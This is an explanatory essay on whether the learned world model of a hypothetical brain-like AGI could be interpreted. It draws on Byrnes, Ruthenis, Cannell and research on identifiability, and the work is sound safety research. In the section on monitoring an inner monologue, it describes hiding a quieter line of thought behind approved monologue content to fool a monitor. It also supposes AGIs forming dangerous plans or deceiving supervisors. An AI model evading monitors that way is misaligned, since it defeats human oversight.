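# How far the learned world model of a brain-like AGI could be interpreted

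## What a brain-like AGI is and what it would mean to read its world model

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, that would use the brain's main principles of learning and decision without copying any particular brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has written a long series of essays on how such a machine might be organised and what could go wrong with it. On his account, its programmers would write a learning algorithm and a reward module, both fairly compact. The machine would learn everything it knew about tyres, tax law or its own programmers from experience, and so build a very large model of the world that no person had written.

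Interpretability is the study of what a trained system represents and computes, by examining its internals. Much of the field's recent work concerns large language models, and it is an open question whether its methods would work better or worse on a brain-like AGI. The question has some practical importance because the AGI's goals would attach to concepts inside its learned model. People who could not read the model would have to guess the AGI's goals from its behaviour.

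### Two subsystems

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps to evaluate and select actions) and the cerebellum are of no use to an animal until they have learned something. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes calls them the Learning Subsystem. On his account, their signals are at first no more helpful than chance and become useful through learning within the animal's lifetime, much like the outputs of a neural network with random initial weights. He thinks the genome supplies their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, so they are not a blank slate, but that it supplies no content.

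The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. *Two subsystems* (2026), the next essay in the series, compares it to the part of a company's software that spells out rules for particular cases. One such rule is to get goosebumps when cold. Another, in mice, is to run when a dark shape, probably a bird, expands in the upper field of view. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem, which is why a human cortex gets good at human things and a squirrel's gets good at burying nuts. In an AGI, written code would do this job. Byrnes's summary of his revisions, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), describes a slot in the source code for the reward function, where programmers could put whatever they liked.

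All of this is a hypothesis. Defenders of innate cognitive modules, among them the psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably reject the idea that the cortex starts without content. One of Byrnes's several arguments for the idea is that the adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. That is under a fifth of a bit per cell, far too little to specify each cell's connections individually, so the fine wiring is probably random and later stages have to learn what to do with it. Consistent with this, genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. The argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where random wiring at the input could coexist with innate structure elsewhere.

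In the magazine Asterisk, another researcher sympathetic to the theory cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put its species-specific detail in those regions. The researcher still calls the theory “far from validated in its details”.

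### The path of a thought

The Learning Subsystem's main product is a world model, the learned structure an agent uses to represent its situation and predict what would follow. It consists of latent variables, which are quantities inferred from observations. For example, a person infers from the light falling on their retina that there is a cake on the table. For most purposes, "latent variable" can be read as "learned concept".

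Byrnes illustrates how the parts work together with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted again ever since. As the fork approaches his mouth for the first time, his world model produces a thought, which is a configuration of latent variables that means roughly "I am about to eat this cake". Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, take that configuration as input. He supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, each of which predicts one signal that the Steering Subsystem can use. One predicts salivation, another a sweet taste, and another goosebumps. A particularly important one predicts valence, which is whether the thought is good or bad overall.

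Before the first bite of cake, the Thought Assessors predict something mildly pleasant. The taste signal then goes separately to the cortex and the brainstem, whose hard-wired circuits react much more strongly than predicted. Each Thought Assessor uses the difference as an error signal and adjusts its connections so that the same configuration will produce a stronger prediction next time. The learned concept of cake now sets off innate reactions, although the Steering Subsystem still has no representation of cake.

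Two years later, Byrnes idly thinks of the cake. The valence predictor gives the thought a good score, which the Steering Subsystem either accepts or overrides. A thought with positive valence persists, can control behaviour and calls up further thoughts, while the world model replaces a thought with negative valence. Workable plans score higher than daydreams because they brought him closer to the real thing in the past, so musing tends to lead to a plan and then to a telephone call to the bakery. If he feels sick, for example, the Steering Subsystem, which receives its own signals from the body, can override the score and mark down any thought that seems to lead towards eating, even if the cake is for next week.

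The valence predictor is close to what researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) call a value function, which is a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a state, plan or thought. Suppose a bite of cake brings a reward of 10, and the estimate shrinks by a tenth for each step away from the bite. Raising the fork then has a value of 9 and opening the box a value of 8.1, although neither brings any reward in itself. The rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, but the values are learned and can be wrong.

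*social agency* (2026) disputes the cake story, arguing that what Byrnes describes as planning with a world model is an association he learned from other people between thinking about food and ordering it. If Byrnes is right, the agent's model contains a sequence of predicted steps before the agent acts on them, and an observer might catch the plan early by reading the model. If the paper is right, the observer may find only a habit, explained mostly by the society that taught it.

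### Why the contents carry no labels

In ordinary software, the programmer knows where each piece of information is stored. Byrnes gives a made-up example of tax-filing code that attaches an extra form if the taxpayer's state is California. A programmer named that variable "state", and anyone can find it, read it and write more rules that use it.

A learned world model has no such line for "cake". The learning algorithm adjusts its parameters (billions or trillions in the brain) to improve predictions, and eventually a pattern of activity comes to stand for cake. Which pattern depends on the random starting point and the order of experience, so two machines running identical code could end up with the concept in different places. The concept may not even have a single location, since Byrnes thinks that a thought such as going to a café involves nearly every part of the cortex at once. Early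 in training, the concept does not exist. The agent may well learn the word "cake" later, but the word would be another learned pattern whose location nobody knows.

The same difficulty arises in animals. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern for expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot connect that pattern to the circuit for running away, because learning determines, after birth, which neurons will carry it. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second, innate visual system in the brainstem. Programmers who wanted an AGI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease would have much the same problem, because their code would have to refer to a concept somewhere in a structure that does not yet exist when they write the code.

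Programmers have one advantage over the genome because they can stop the machine after it has learned and look inside it. The whole case for interpretability depends on this, but Byrnes warns against counting on it because of scale, continual change and commercial pressure.

### The algorithm, the contents and the wants

A claim that people would "understand" a brain-like AGI could mean that they understand how it learns, what it has learned, or what it wants. Someone could understand one of these without the others, and the first is likely to be much the easiest. Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to be far simpler than what it produces, and present-day networks support this view. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, nudges each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. A student can learn it in an afternoon, but researchers have spent years trying to understand the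 networks it trains. Understanding the algorithm also isn't enough to know what a system has learned, since the same algorithm will learn chess from one set of data and rewards and Go from another.

Two people can know all the same facts about prinsesstårta, such as its taste, its price and where to buy it, while one longs for a slice and the other, who was ill after the last one, cannot bear to look at it. In Byrnes's model, the difference lies in the connections from the concept to the Thought Assessors, so someone who managed to read every concept in the world model would still miss it.

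Reading the reward code would not be enough either. People want to get out of debt, though no innate drive is about debt. Such wants develop from drives, learned concepts and the accidents of an individual history. In Byrnes's model, credit for a reaction goes, to a first approximation, to whatever thought is active at the time. He retells a story of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took it for love, and found out later that evening that she had the flu. Someone with a complete description of her innate reactions could not have predicted that she would, for a few hours, attribute the feeling to her date.

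### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

The tools people would use to interpret such a system come from work on artificial neural networks. The basic unit these tools work with is the feature, a direction or pattern in a network's activity that represents something. If the activity of a group of neurons changes in a particular pattern whenever a picture contains a cake, that pattern is a cake feature.

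A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher might record a thousand neurons while the network processes pictures, half of which show cake, and fit a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that separates the pictures with cake from those without. If the probe also works on new pictures, the neurons carry information about whether a picture shows cake, but the network may not use that information. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as clues rather than explanations.

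Often no neuron in a network stands for just one thing. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Suppose a network with only two neurons has to store three features: cake, rain and debt. It can assign them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. When only cake is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and the network recovers cake perfectly if it ignores negative readings. When cake and rain are both active at strength 1, each reads only ½. When all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, both neurons are at zero, and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Researchers study superposition in toy networks about this simple, which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*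 (2026) compares to model organisms in biology.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the first network's activity, each f is the strength of that feature at the moment, and training pushes most of the f's to zero. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the dictionary might hold 16,000 entries, with twenty active at a time. A person then looks through the situations that activate entry 7,312, sees a lot of bakeries and guesses that the entry means "cake". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between such features and human concepts as unsettled. As its title suggests, a feature labeled "coffee" may also activate on coffins.

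### How a transformer differs

Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, mainly to predict the next piece of human-written text, and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning determines all the competent behaviour of a brain or a brain-like AGI, while imitation determines most of a language model's. This contrast weakens as developers add more reinforcement learning, though Byrnes held to it in his 2026 revision. A transformer's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so researchers can run the same network on the same input repeatedly. A brain-like AGI would keep learning during use, which is called online learning, so its network would change between one examination and the next. A transformer can also write out its reasoning before it answers,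 which gives researchers something to read, though the words may not describe the computation faithfully. A brain-like AGI could presumably talk, as people do, but nothing in Byrnes's design requires it to think in sentences.

### Three tests

*From Approximation to Emergence* sets a demanding standard for explanations of network behaviour. They must identify particular internal parts, show how the parts combine, predict new examples and hold up in experiments that change those parts. Applied to reading a world model, this standard gives three practical tests.

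One test is whether someone who has read the model can predict what the agent will do in a situation it has not met before. They should be able to predict, for instance, that it will take the longer way home because a bakery has opened on that route. Such predictions are often possible without looking inside the agent, so it is fair to compare them with those of an observer who has seen only its past behaviour.

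Another is to locate a named concept. For "cake", this means finding the pattern that is active when the agent sees a cake, remembers one or plans to buy one, and quiet when a cake box turns out to contain shoes. One difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and people then name the ones they recognise. A safety team would instead start from a name, such as "deceiving my supervisor", and need to find the matching pattern.

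The most demanding test is to change the concept and see whether the expected effect follows. A sparse autoencoder makes the change itself fairly simple. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one can "clamp" a model to a feature by pushing its activity in that feature's direction. If the cake feature is what it seems, suppressing it should stop the calls to the bakery but leave the agent able to buy bread. Side effects count against the reading, and so does having to push hard, because a hard enough push puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behavior may reveal little about how it normally works.

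Cake is an easy case for all three because people already have the concept and a word for it. An AGI that kept learning would also form concepts that no person has. People could still try to predict its behaviour, and someone who found such a concept by chance could try changing it, but nobody could search for it by name.

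## The arguments for and against greater transparency

People who expect a brain-like AGI to be easier to interpret than a language model often point to its separate components. A transformer stores its knowledge and its response tendencies in the same weights, and the code does not separate them. In Byrnes's design, the world model, the Thought Assessors and the reward code are different components, and the programmers know which is which even if they cannot interpret the learned ones. They could therefore copy the world model and query it without the AGI's motivations affecting the result.

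### Querying the world model alone

In an online exchange, a reader suggested one version of this idea to Byrnes. Engineers would connect the world model to the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, and run the two together to simulate possible futures. If those futures contained far more deaths than ordinary human conduct causes, the engineers would discard the policy and train another.

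For this to work, the world model must be separable from the rest of the system. Byrnes's own account makes that doubtful, because in it valence determines which thoughts persist and which the world model replaces. He thinks a cortex-like algorithm does nothing very useful without some reinforcement learning attached. Engineers could attach a substitute that favours thoughts relevant to their question, but it would probably be another learned component that they would also have to understand.

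The world model also has to contain what the engineers want to know. An AI that learns to drive will learn to notice heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility, but it has no reason to keep track of planes overhead. Engineers who queried its world model about planes would get nothing useful. A general AI would leave out much less, but it could still leave out things that matter to people and don't affect its decisions.

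Finally, the engineers have to understand the future that the AI imagines. Byrnes imagined a world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, one of which links node 1984357 to node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. That connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes, and Byrnes asked what procedure would reveal whether the plan kills 200 million people. The AI's division into parts tells engineers where to look, which is an advantage over a transformer, but they still need labels that tell them what the nodes mean.

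### One format for every concept

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay in circulation by February 2023, the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis argues that a complete reading of an AGI's world model would be enough to align it (get it to pursue what people intend), even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Engineers could find the concept they wanted the AGI to pursue and make that concept the target of training. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it, which would not inherit the old policy's goals.

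Ruthenis thinks such a reading is feasible for two reasons. First, he accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to learn the same concepts because the world itself favours them. Second, he expects that when two complex, specialised systems work together, a channel with a stable format forms between them, much as human languages have syntax. Many parts of the system, including a planner and a large number of learned rules of thumb, need access to the world model's concepts, so those concepts should share a format that stays stable over time. Researchers who worked out the format could decode the whole model at once. Ruthenis sees no reason to expect the same uniformity inside the rules of thumb, which people would have to interpret one by one.

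The argument also requires a single world model instead of many small ones. Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If it never does both at once, it can learn a separate model for each. But if its opponent argues with it during a match, arguing may distract them from the board, and their moves may reveal how they think. The AI then does better if it combines what it knows about both activities. A single model is even more useful if the AI has a planner, because it is hard to predict which facts will matter for which goal.

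The language models of the time did not fit this picture well, as Ruthenis acknowledges. Researchers had edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It wrote as if the tower stood in Rome when prompted about the tower, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects that researchers had partly failed to see a unified model that was there, and that such a model becomes useful only at a higher level of capability. Either explanation could be true, but together they mean that results from the only systems available for testing could not refute his prediction.

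Even if the interface argument is correct, it doesn't show that researchers could fully interpret the world model. Suppose that every concept is a list of 500 numbers in the same layout. A researcher who discovered the layout could extract all ten million concepts and still not know which one was cake. The planner can work without that label because learned connections already link the concept to its uses. To get from format to meaning, Ruthenis has to rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and several people who commented on the essay challenged him on this. One pointed out that a model might contain several near-copies of a human concept, each dividing up the world slightly differently. Another was very optimistic about finding the concept of a chair but very pessimistic about finding human values. Ruthenis conceded that "human values" might be a muddled concept, but he expected other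 possible targets, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), to be more concrete.

He is also less sure about reading what an AI imagines than about reading its store of concepts, because rules of thumb may change an imagined scene from one state to another in opaque ways. This could make it harder to screen plans by watching them play out in the AI's imagination.

### Monitoring an inner monologue

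Jacob Cannell's argument needs much less of the world model to be readable. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (September 2022), he predicts that near-term AGI will come from deep learning and resemble the brain in essential ways. He has added in online discussions that such an AGI would naturally have an inner monologue that people could monitor.

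Cannell reasons that an AGI that works with people has to exchange complex thoughts with them through speech or text, which carries very little information per second, so part of the system must learn to compress its internal state into language. He thinks that human brains came to use this compressed code internally as well, as an inner monologue, and that an AGI probably would too. The monologue would be a good place to monitor because it sits near the top of the brain's hierarchy of abstraction, where each bit carries the most useful information. A monitor would learn very little from the early visual cortex, which is near the bottom. Overseers could store the monologue, search it, and train other models to examine any moment in more detail.

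The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an AGI could produce language when it needed to speak without keeping up a constant inner monologue. He can switch off his own monologue, and he finds that his thoughts move faster when they don't wait for words. Cannell replied that a few highly capable people with inner monologues are enough to show that a monologue is no great handicap, and he guessed that switching off the brain's language production would save only about 10%. This is a fair reply to the worry about efficiency. It supports the claim that designers could build an AGI that thinks partly in words, but Cannell originally claimed that a brain-like AGI would do so naturally. The reply also doesn't establish how much of the thinking happens in words, even in people who narrate constantly. Both sides rely heavily on introspection, which is poor evidence about what the rest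 of the brain does.

Another participant described filling a loud inner monologue with approved thoughts while a quieter, more fragmentary line of thought ran behind it. They weren't very good at this but expected to improve a lot with a weekend's practice. Few people have reason to practise, but an AGI whose overseers monitored its monologue might have a strong one.

A further difficulty is that Cannell himself suggests, in a footnote to his essay, that AGIs could share synapses directly and avoid the slow, highly compressed channel of language. If so, copies of an AGI could exchange most of what they learned without putting it into words, and only their dealings with people would create pressure towards language.

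### Byrnes's four objections

Byrnes says in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* that he had talked to a number of people who saw interpretability as a silver bullet for brain-like AGI. In January 2026 he responded by adding a passage to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He grants that people might be able to understand any particular entry in the world model, given enough time, but raises four objections to relying on this.

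Some knowledge may resist description. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of implicit heuristics that neither they nor anyone else can easily put into words. An inspector might find a pattern that becomes active when a customer is close to agreeing, yet be unable to explain well what activates it. This is a serious obstacle to translating a world model into English, but less so to predicting the sale, or to suppressing the pattern to see whether the sale falls through, since neither requires a full description.

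The next difficulty is scale. If one entry takes careful scrutiny, it is unclear how anyone would deal with millions. The AGI would also keep learning as it ran, so its developers might have to pause it repeatedly to reanalyse its knowledge and desires. If they did, they would lose out to "the more careless firm down the block", which would be running 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

The objection about competition is different because it concerns firms, and it applies to any safety measure that slows a developer down. A rule that bound every developer could in principle remove this objection, but no rule could make the salesperson's knowledge easier to describe.

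Byrnes would like to use interpretability research as one component of a safety plan, but he objects to the argument that because interpretability is tractable, nobody needs to worry about safety.

### What the reading would cost

A rough calculation helps to separate the problem of scale from the problem of change. As an illustration, take the ten million entries that Byrnes imagined and suppose that a trained person needs five minutes for each:

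10,000,000 entries × 5 minutes = 50,000,000 minutes ≈ 833,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 417 person-years. Neither input is an estimate of what a real AGI would require, and its world model could be far larger.

At $100 an hour, the reading would cost about $83 million, which a large technology company could afford. Reading a billion connections at ten seconds each would take nearly another 1,400 person-years. A rich and patient developer could still finish the work if the model didn't change in the meantime.

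Continual learning would add much more work. Byrnes guesses that a person edits their world model about five times a second. If a reader needed five minutes to check each edit, a single AGI working at human speed would occupy 1,500 readers around the clock. Most edits would be too trivial to justify five minutes of checking, such as recording where someone left their keys, but someone or something would first have to separate them from the important ones.

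AI systems could do much of this work. If an AI reader took five seconds per entry, a thousand copies could read the ten million entries in about 14 hours. In principle this removes the labour problem, but it assumes a lot about the AI readers.

AIs that label the entries in a world model would have to be accurate, and experiments on automated labelling so far mostly concern language models. If the model had ten million entries, an error rate of 1% would leave 100,000 wrong labels. People could estimate the overall error rate well by checking a random sample of 1,000 entries. But if only twenty entries concerned deceiving supervisors, the sample would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. The AIs would also have to explain what they find, and an AI that grasped a salesperson's heuristics might be no better than the salesperson at putting them into words.

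A system that reads an AGI's thoughts would need to be both fast and trustworthy, which is harder to achieve than either alone. Byrnes doubts that an AGI could judge the thoughts of an equally capable AGI in real time, and thinks that even a thousandfold speed advantage would probably not be enough. He offers little support for that figure, and a system that looked only for signs of deception would have an easier job than one that had to judge every thought. However, a system as capable as the AGI it examined would itself need to be safe, and its developers could not establish that by the same method without another such system. A weaker system would be easier to trust but more likely to miss things. Byrnes similarly argues that in a tower of AGIs, each steering the next, the first has to be safe for some other reason.

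### Whether the comparison is a red herring

Byrnes calls the comparison with language models a "red herring" because developers of a brain-like AGI would have to deal with his four problems even if language models were harder to interpret. In the online exchange, he compared choosing between the two kinds of AI to choosing between asteroids 100 km and 150 km across. He would choose the smaller asteroid, but either would kill everyone.

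The analogy works if inspection is useless below some high threshold. If partial inspection has some value, differences in legibility can matter even when neither design is legible enough to be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 30% of dangerous plans in one design and 60% in another. If an independent safeguard, such as tight limits on what the machine can access, stops 80% of the plans the inspectors miss, then 14% of dangerous plans get through in the less legible design and 8% in the more legible one.

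The gap between the two designs still matters when a single failure would be catastrophic. If the machine forms ten dangerous plans, inspection alone has a 0.6% chance of catching them all in the more legible design and less than a 0.001% chance in the other. Both designs would almost certainly let at least one plan through, which makes the choice similar to Byrnes's two asteroids. With the additional safeguard, the chances of stopping all ten rise to about 43% and 22%. These figures depend on the two safeguards failing independently, which is less likely if the machine is trying to evade both. Even so, the gap matters most when inspection is one safeguard among several, which is how Byrnes would use it.

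He also relies on relative legibility elsewhere in his series, when he considers whether people should write an AGI's learning algorithm themselves or have an automated search, modelled on evolution, produce the entire system. Although he thinks neither design would be legible enough, he prefers the hand-written algorithm partly because its results would be less opaque than those of the search, where people would be lucky even to locate the world model.

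Byrnes's better support for the red herring claim is his view that developers don't really have the choice. He believes that language models' reliance on imitation prevents them from working out new things far beyond what people already know, as human societies have done. If he is right, someone who wants an AGI cannot choose a language model to make inspection easier. This forecast is contestable, though, and his four objections don't support it. Even if it is correct, relative legibility would still matter when developers chose between brain-like designs.

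### What transformers have in their favour

The case for brain-like AGI rests mostly on its separate parts. Transformers have other advantages, and designers could carry some of them over.

Fixed weights let researchers build on each other's findings about the same network for months. A brain-like AGI could share part of this advantage because, as it would be software, its developers could save a copy, switch off learning and study it for as long as they liked, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Their findings would be true of the copy but might not stay true of the original as it kept learning. Switching off learning permanently would avoid that problem but severely limit the AGI. Byrnes likens a person without continual learning to someone with complete anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Transformers take in new information during use, but they hold it in temporary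 activity, and much of it comes from text that people can also read.

Language models' written reasoning is harder to carry over to a brain-like AGI. A standard transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, usually around 100 or fewer according to Cannell's 2022 essay. To reason beyond that depth, it has to produce text and take it back in as input. Lengthy reasoning therefore leaves a written trace, though the trace may not be faithful. The brain has loops, so its activity can circulate for as long as a problem requires without producing a word. Designers could force a brain-like AGI to route its longer deliberations through language, and Cannell's argument gives some reason to think this would impair performance only modestly. But if the restriction slowed the system at all, a competitor would have a reason to remove it.

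Of the advantages language models have, training on human language would be the easiest for a brain-like AGI to share, since it could read the same books and websites. In Byrnes's account, it would treat a sentence as another part of the world to predict and explain, and would talk that way itself only if it had some reason to, whereas a language model imitates what it reads. It would probably still learn many of the concepts that people write about, and an inspector could look for them by giving it text and recording which patterns became active. These shared concepts would help people understand what the AGI knows more than what it wants. They would also cover less and less of the world model as the AGI kept learning from its own experience.

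## Mathematical results on whether learned concepts must match the world's or ours

An AGI that learned without labels might still arrive at concepts people would recognise, if its experience ruled out any others. Statisticians have studied a simple version of this problem for decades.

Suppose that cakes vary in two independent ways, sweetness and richness, and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). An agent that has never heard either word could describe the same cakes with two other numbers:

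u = (sweetness + richness) / √2

v = (richness − sweetness) / √2

These are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. Roughly, u measures how much icing a cake has, since icing adds both sugar and butter, and v measures whether the cake is richer than it is sweet. A cake that scores 1 on both original scales has a u of about 1.41 and a v of 0. u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians, and a scatter plot of the cakes has the same round shape on either pair of axes.

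A world model built on u and v therefore predicts every observation just as well as one built on sweetness and richness. Its decoder, the part that maps latent variables to predicted observations, only has to rotate the axes back first. The agent could not learn which pair to use from unlabelled cakes, however many it observed.

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. They think it is futile to interpret the quantities inside a model without this property.

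If the decoder is linear, meaning that each observation is a weighted sum of the factors, an agent can recover the factors when they are independent and non-Gaussian. Suppose sweetness and richness are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The scatter plot is now a square, and turning it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When u is near its maximum, v must be near 0, so u and v are no longer independent, and an agent that looks for independent latents will reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to separate mixed signals into their original sources, though it cannot recover the sources' order, sign or scale.

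### Why nonlinear decoders are harder

A realistic world model needs a nonlinear decoder, because a photograph of a cake is not a weighted sum of the cake's properties. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts how the factors combine. They expanded the paper into a journal article in 1999.

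Height and weight illustrate the difficulty. They are strongly related, but one can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles have the same spread at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. One could instead keep weight and replace height with a height percentile among people of the same weight. In both cases, the two numbers are independent and together determine a person's height and weight. Independence alone would therefore allow any observed quantity to count as one of the world's basic factors.

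Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which each latent variable tracks a single factor of variation. Any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density can be transformed in infinitely many one-to-one ways that preserve their joint distribution but make every new factor depend on every old one. A learner that sees only the observations cannot distinguish the original factors from the transformed ones, so its latents must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

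The proof extends the rotation trick to other distributions. Suppose sweetness and richness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cake scores 0.84 and 0.50. The steps are:

1. Replace each score with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, which gives 0.99 and 0.
2. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives 0.70 and −0.70.
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives 0.76 and 0.24.

Doing this to every cake produces two new scores that are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but a small change in sweetness now changes both. The rotation can no longer be detected from the square, because the first step bends the square into a round cloud and the last step bends it back. Rotating by other angles gives other solutions.

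The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It also covers every possible way of generating data, whereas the real world may be more orderly. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some methods may naturally settle on the right solution. Still, the theorem implies that a method can succeed only if it makes helpful assumptions and the world fits them. Locatello and colleagues could not reliably obtain disentangled representations without labels in an experiment with more than 12,000 models.

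Labels make interpretation easier. In the first example, sweetness equals (u − v)/√2, so a probe trained on cakes that people had tasted and scored would find it easily. If the latents mixed the concepts nonlinearly, a simple probe could fail, but the information would still be there. The theorem undermines the hope of examining an unlabelled world model one latent at a time and finding that each means one thing.

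### What context and time add

Suppose the agent also knows which bakery each cake came from. In one bakery sweetness has a variance of 4 and richness a variance of 1, and in another the variances are swapped. Sweetness and richness are independent within each bakery, but the covariance of u and v is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the first and +1.5 in the second. A model whose latents must be independent within every bakery therefore cannot use u and v as its latents.

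The bakery is an auxiliary variable, something the agent observes alongside the data. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that such a variable can make a nonlinear model identifiable. The main conditions are:

- The factors are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and each follows a distribution from a broad family that includes the Gaussian.
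- Apart from noise, different combinations of factors always produce different observations.
- The auxiliary variable changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways. With n factors and k adjustable parameters for each, it needs at least nk + 1 settings.

Two factors whose means and variances both change would need five bakeries, and ten million would need 20,000,001 settings. Given some further technical conditions, any model of this form that perfectly fits unlimited data recovers the true factors, except for their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. This result doesn't hold for Gaussian factors when only their means change. If the bakeries differ only in how sweet and rich their cakes are on average, u and v are uncorrelated in every bakery, so the ambiguity returns.

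Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, using the segment as the auxiliary variable. The learned latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while three methods that ignored the segment failed to recover them.

The auxiliary variable can also be the time or the recent past. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a network to distinguish observations paired with their real auxiliary variable from observations paired with a shuffled one. To do this well, the network has to learn how the factors vary with that variable, which is enough to recover them under the paper's assumptions.

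An agent that lives through time would have plenty of context. It would know where it was and what had just happened, and it would keep meeting new settings. This is probably the easiest of the helpful conditions for a brain-like AGI to meet, but the rest of the theorem fits it less well. Rain and umbrellas go together even when the agent knows the time and place. A closed box looks the same whether it holds cake or shoes, so the agent may need to remember what went into it. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, which matters for an AGI that learns partly from text, although their experiments suggest that something similar holds for discrete data.

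Identifiability also depends on the model, so the right experience is not enough. If the AGI's learning algorithm did not favour latents that are independent within each context, the theorem would not apply, however much context the AGI had.

### What action adds

Suppose the agent can bake. Adding sugar raises only sweetness, by 1, which changes u by 0.71 and v by −0.71. Adding butter raises only richness, by 1, which changes both u and v by 0.71. Each action changes one latent on the original axes but two on the rotated axes. An agent that prefers explanations in which few latents change at once will therefore choose sweetness and richness, even if nobody has named them.

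The same preference helps an agent that only watches, if only a few things in the world usually change at a time. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to biology. Deliberate interventions give stronger evidence because the agent knows what it did and can do it again.

Interventions can favour concepts other than the ones people use. If the agent only ever adds icing, u goes up by 1.41 and v does not change, so the agent has good reason to treat icing as basic and sweetness as derived. Its concepts depend on which interventions it can make. A general AGI would have many ways to change a cake, but it could not make a country more honest while holding its wealth constant. Its experience would probably determine its concepts of motives and institutions less fully than its concepts of things it can handle, and a safety team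 would care a lot about its concepts of motives and institutions.

### What a restricted decoder adds

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to limit how the decoder may use the latents. Suppose a picture shows two cakes side by side, and the decoder draws each one from its own latents. No latent can then mix the sweetness of the left cake with that of the right one, because changing it would alter both halves of the picture. A latent could still mix two properties of the same cake. Shadows and overlaps also complicate the division, because one object then affects how another looks.

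An agent would constantly encounter objects, but it would have such a decoder only if its designers built one or its learning algorithm produced one. The restriction also helps little with concepts that are not objects, such as debt.

Mathematicians have also tried more general restrictions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves that a model is identifiable if its decoder is a conformal map, a function that preserves angles. The paper describes earlier results of this kind as rather limited. There is no obvious reason why the process that turns the state of the world into a camera image should preserve angles.

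Research on these conditions continues. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines changes in the factors with restrictions on how they mix. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes another principle for identifiability. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) is an attempt at an approach that does not start from a generative model.

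### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ruthenis relied on to get from format to meaning, comes from John Wentworth. He proposes that only a small part of the detail in any system matters far away from it, that different minds converge on the same summaries of this detail, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. For example, the position of each molecule in a room makes almost no difference to anyone next door, but the temperature might.

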